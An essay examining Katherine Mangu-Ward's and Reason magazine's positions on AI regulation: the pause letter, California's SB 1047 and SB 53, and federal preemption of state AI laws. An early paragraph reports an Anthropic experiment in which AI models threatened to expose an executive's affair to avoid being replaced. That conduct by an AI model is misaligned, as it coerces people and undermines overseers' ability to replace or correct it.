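Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that people have always feared new technologies and always believe this time is different. "It's not different," she said. She doesn't think people are good at predicting and preventing the specific harms of a technology.

Mangu-Ward described how AI image generators improved while Reason was producing its June 2024 issue. When work began, they drew hands with too many fingers and misspelled the text in pictures. By the time the issue was finished a few months later, they had improved enough that readers could see the difference from one page to another. She expected the pace of improvement to increase.

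A bigger difference is that software can now take actions its owner never chose. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models from several companies managed email at a fictional firm. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and the models often threatened to expose him. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice. But older machines such as reactors couldn't blackmail anyone, so their history offers little guidance on how to handle a machine that might.

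Developers have also begun to act on their own warnings. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model Maher complained about, it gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. This supports both sides a little, because it suggests that a new model can be dangerous enough for its maker to restrict access to it, and that a company can do so without a licensing agency.

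### What she wants instead of rules

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that lawmakers should approach any regulation with humility. She said people should use AI responsibly, the companies that own it should release it responsibly, and the public should be forgiving when they "screw up". She tries never to say that the free market will take care of something, because that makes the market sound like a deity. The market is made of people, she said, "just like Soylent", and those people still have to make good choices.

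Her example of an error to forgive was Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew a multi-ethnic army when asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. That error is easy to forgive, since the pictures embarrassed Google and hurt hardly anyone. She didn't tell Sellgren who would decide whether a release was responsible, or what should happen to a company whose release was irresponsible.

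She also wants nervous people to try AI for themselves. If you take a supporter of gun control to a shooting range, she said, they almost always come out thinking they may have overstated the fear. She thinks the same is true of AI, and that people will relax when they realise that Gmail uses it to finish their sentences. Trying a tool is a good way to ease vague dread, but an afternoon at the range doesn't teach you how many people guns kill, and using autocomplete teaches you little about a model that breaks into computers.

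### The Roundtable and television

There is little record of what Mangu-Ward has said about AI on air. The Fund for American Studies, an educational nonprofit, interviewed her about ChatGPT and her synthetic voice in *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Exploring the Future of AI*. Her biography there mentions appearances on Fox, MSNBC, C-SPAN and Real Time, but Grabien's *Katherine Mangu-Ward*, her profile in an archive of broadcast clips, has no transcripts of them.

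She appears more often on The Reason Roundtable, the magazine's weekly podcast. She was a panelist on *Now Is the Best Time To Embrace Artificial Intelligence*, an early episode about ChatGPT; *MAGA Is Wrong About AI. Trump Is Right* (2025), about a speech by Senator Josh Hawley; and *Should Libertarians Support Federal AI Regulation?* (2025), in which the editors argued over President Trump's order blocking state AI laws. It is unclear from the show notes who took which side.

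One episode, from 2 June 2025, has a usable machine-made transcript, Metacast's *Artificial Intelligence Is Making Everything Weird* (2025). It has no speaker labels, but the host, Peter Suderman, names Mangu-Ward before her main answers. She sounded less worried in this episode than she had with Sellgren. Suderman brought up an essay by a LinkedIn executive who argued that AI was eliminating entry-level jobs for graduates, and asked whether this gave her pause about her "AI boosterism". "Honestly, no," she said. She said she had tried to come up with a reservation but didn't feel one. If companies lose their old ways of training beginners, she said, "we'll figure it out". Someone on the panel objected that most people wouldn't find this comforting.

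She was equally cheerful about AI's effect on schools. She was glad to see the five-paragraph essay die, and she expected the idea that writing with AI is cheating to disappear entirely. She said ChatGPT's research tool produced better research than any intern had ever given her. She didn't mention extinction, surveillance or AI developers' own fears, though nobody asked her about them.

She also dismissed the complaint that everything is happening too fast. She said radical change always feels too fast to brains built for walking around the savannah looking for antelope. She may be right, but then feeling rushed is not evidence either way about how fast AI is moving.

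Her colleague Matt Welch gave the episode's most concrete example of harm. A listener's elderly parents lost their life savings after a phone call in their daughter's voice, saying she had hit a pregnant woman with her car and needed bail money. Welch pointed out that people could copy Mangu-Ward's voice too. She had told Sellgren that copying it took only Reason's old podcasts and a short phrase, recorded to prove that the voice was hers. Courts can punish a fraud like this after the fact, as libertarians prefer, but only if the police can find the caller.

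## What Reason published on the AI pause, SB 1047 and state AI laws

Apart from the Roundtable episode on President Trump's order, Mangu-Ward doesn't seem to have written or said anything about SB 1047 or whether the federal government should override state AI laws. Reason's position on particular laws comes from her staff and outside contributors. Ronald Bailey wrote the earliest pieces.

### The pause letter

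In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should step in and make them stop if the main developers wouldn't all do so. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed the letter. Bailey (2023) replied on 30 March in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, which he reworked for the magazine as *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*.

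Bailey objected most to the letter's demand that developers build powerful systems only once they are confident the effects will be positive. He thinks people don't have that kind of foresight, and cites failed predictions as evidence. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and the head of the Smithsonian Institution predicted that three quarters of animal species would be extinct by 2000.

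The Russell example is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be left to list a correct prophecy of human extinction. Russell spoke a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and humanity's survival through the century tells us little about how likely it was. The predictions of famine and species loss are fairer tests. Bailey also lists hopeful forecasts that failed, such as colonies on the moon, so his evidence is that people predict badly in both directions. That counts equally against certainty that AI will be safe or unsafe.

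His alternative is trial and error. He quotes Sam Altman, who said OpenAI released weaker versions first to avoid a "one shot to get it right" situation. This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but a weaker one against a six-month pause, during which everyone could have kept using GPT-4 and finding its faults. It also works only if weak models have the same faults as strong ones, which is doubtful for faults that come from greater capability.

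Bailey also predicted that a pause wouldn't hold because China was unlikely to join. No Western government proposed one, so nobody found out what China would have done. But he was right that developers wouldn't stop voluntarily. Musk, for example, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### Trial without error

Bailey explained the theory behind this in May 2024, in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. He criticized a Hawaii bill that would have explicitly written the precautionary principle into law. The bill would have created an office to decide when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers, and it called for "affirmative proof of safety" from developers.

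Bailey relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticized what he called "trial without error" in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. People mostly learn whether a thing is harmful by trying it, so a rule that allows only trials already known to be harmless allows hardly any. People then carry on as before, with the existing dangers, some of which the forbidden trials would have reduced. Bailey's examples are new medicines, driverless cars and safer materials. Mangu-Ward's point about the AI tutor is similar, but Wildavsky's argument is harder for a cautious regulator to dismiss, because he argues that caution can fail to keep people safe.

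Wildavsky defended trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid big ones. That requires the errors to be small, and Bailey doesn't ask whether errors with the most capable AI would be small. He also exaggerates the precautionary principle when he says it requires proof that a product "will never ever cause anyone anywhere harm", since the wording in the Hawaii bill was "substantial possible risk".

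Bailey would rely on existing regulators and product liability lawsuits instead of a new agency. He takes this approach from Adam Thierer, who wants governments to treat algorithms as innocent until proven guilty. Thierer had counted more than 500 state AI bills by then.

Thierer thought California's SB 1047 was among the worst AI bills. Bailey wrote that a developer could face criminal penalties if somebody used its model for nefarious purposes. That was wrong. The crime in the California Legislature's spring draft was perjury, so a developer risked prosecution only for lying to the state about its compliance. Such mistakes were common that spring. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was sceptical of the bill at first but changed his mind in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, concluding that it had sounded bad because people were misrepresenting it.

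### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the cost threshold when it called the requirements "not onerous".

The bill's main concern was "critical harm", which meant one of four things:

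- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other harms of comparable severity

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it. Developers also had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not retaliate against whistleblowers.

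Wiener softened the bill in August. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he replaced the criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. It reserved the largest fines for violations that hurt somebody, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to the public. For a first violation, those fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of the audits from 2028 to 2026.

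### Would it have ended open-source AI?

Reason made its fullest case against SB 1047 in August 2024, in *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The bill would have made the original developer responsible for many of those copies. Reason argued that companies would therefore keep their models closed, and that start-ups and universities, which can't afford to train their own, would lose the most.

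Many people who aren't libertarians agreed. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said developers would stop releasing open models in response, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the bill would "shackle" open-source development. Reason also cited a federal report of 30 July that advised against immediately restricting open weights, though it also recommended that the government keep watching for evidence that restrictions had become necessary.

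Reason quoted the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). As the article said, that version required an annual certification under penalty of perjury, but the clause was no longer in the bill when the Assembly voted on 28 August.

The article was mostly right about modified copies. Under the July text, a retrained copy became somebody else's responsibility only if that person used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to retrain it. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, the biggest open model of the day, from scratch. Hardly anyone who downloads a model spends nearly that much on changing it, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for almost every altered copy. (The final text added a $10 million cost threshold. Read literally, it leaves copies that somebody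 retrained for less than that out of the definition of a derivative, which looks like a drafting mistake.)

But the article overstated what the bill required of developers. It said they would need "superhuman foresight", while the July text required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The article also called "critical harms" a vague catch-all, right after listing several of the harms the bill used to define the term. Only the last of the bill's four categories of harm is open-ended, and it is limited to harms of comparable severity.

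Its worst omission was the thresholds that determined which developers the bill covered. The article implied that open-source developers in general would have to hire auditors. Llama 3.1 used well under half of the computing power that would have brought it under the bill. A start-up that built on Llama would have had no duties under the bill, and would have suffered only if Meta had decided against releasing a later, larger model, which is a reasonable worry. Brooks (2024) made this more careful argument in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, writing that a bill aimed at large companies might unintentionally suppress open releases. He ran public policy at Stability AI, which released open models, so he had an interest in the outcome.

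Wiener told a sceptical crowd at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Other supporters of the bill, as the Carnegie Endowment summarised them, said the amendments made between February and August had largely dealt with the problem, and that the bill mostly turned into law what most developers had already promised voluntarily. The Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine, had argued in *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* that nobody can shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. By 3 July, an amendment had addressed this complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

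The amendments did not remove the central disagreement. If a company's tests showed that its model, with the safeguards removed, would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company could hardly publish the weights and still claim to have taken reasonable care. SB 1047 was meant to stop that release, and would have. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a mistake would be permanent. Reason's article doesn't discuss such a model, and treats the end of open release as a sufficient objection whatever the model can do.

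The article also fits badly with the alternative Bailey had offered in May. If existing law already holds developers liable for misuse they should have foreseen, SB 1047's liability gave open-source developers little more to fear. If it doesn't, product liability can't work as Bailey proposed. A libertarian could reply that courts should handle such cases after an injury, without requiring protocols and audits beforehand. But that is mainly an objection to the protocols and audits, and Reason's August article objected at least as much to the liability.

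Bailey quoted a better argument from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who set it out at length in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). Howard compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If the law makes the maker liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with large legal teams will make such tools. The comparison works well for most uses of AI, but word processors don't give step-by-step help with attacking a power grid. The big businesses also didn't act as if the bill would protect them, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

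### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he was concerned about which models it covered. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Reason got the result it wanted, but Newsom's objection was nearly the opposite of its own. A law that met his objection would have covered more developers, including some of the small ones Reason wanted to protect.

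Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, his office also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had called the bill "a very sensible approach" and wanted legislation "with real teeth".

The law that followed was weaker. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill while they worked. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final one on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require audits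 or a shutdown capability, or hold developers responsible for what other people do with altered copies of their models, so it leaves out most of what Reason had complained about.

### Overriding the states

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was nearly 20,000 words long, according to the investment firm Lux Capital. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about models that passed the same 10^26 threshold and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That left the states as the main source of new AI rules, and Reason's writers began asking the federal government to stop the states.

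House Republicans had put a moratorium into that year's budget bill. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. In June, Reason published *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*, which argued that only the richest laboratories can cope with so many different rules. Supporters in the Senate cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, according to LawAI, a legal research group. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

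This is an odd cause for libertarians, who usually want power spread out among the states so that a bad rule does limited damage and people can move away from it. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) gives Reason's answer by quoting Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. Chilson says state experiments are fine while they stay contained, but "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". A developer sells the same model everywhere, so a rule that changes the model in California changes it in Ohio too, and Ohioans can't vote out California's legislators.

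That argument has merit and a long history. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states partly so that they can't obstruct each other's commerce. But the argument justifies overriding a law like SB 1047 much better than it justifies a moratorium on nearly all state AI laws. For example, a state that stops its own agencies from using AI to decide who gets welfare doesn't harm other states.

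The moratorium would have put almost no federal rules in place of the state laws, which suits someone who wants less government in total. But in December 2025 Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* called for a "nationwide regulatory framework" to give developers clarity. Somebody would have to write and enforce that framework, and companies that want to shape it would have to lobby only one government. The same article suggests that Anthropic wants regulation because large firms can afford to comply with it, a suspicion that applies equally to federal rules. It also reports that Representative Thomas Massie, probably the most libertarian member of Congress, opposed preemption as federal overreach.

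Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't repeal a state's law by himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption since the order, partly on that ground. The next president could also revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

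Only Congress can settle the matter for longer, and by early December 2026 it had not. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, though a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats then won the midterm elections. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation, which the president could veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive for now but considers a federal standard possible.

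The election shows the risk in Reason's position. In 2025 preemption meant that a federal government friendly to AI companies would stop California from regulating them. But once Congress has taken over AI regulation from the states, a later majority can create the agency and licences that Mangu-Ward opposes, and no state will be able to offer developers looser rules.

### Whether the danger is real

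Reason's writers also differ over how seriously to take the danger from AI. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines would kill everyone. Chilson calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and says the book offers a string of thought experiments instead.

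Mangu-Ward is less confident. She told Sellgren that maybe she thought it could happen. Chilson's standard is easier to defend against the book than against people with more moderate worries, because Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, and near certainty needs a great deal of evidence. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent is claiming much less, so Chilson could be right about the book without giving that person any reason to worry less.

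Robby Soave sounds closer to Mangu-Ward in Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026). He thinks the doomsayers are mistaken but warns his own side against paranoia and bad faith. Mangu-Ward had likewise told Sellgren that rent seeking couldn't explain all the fear.
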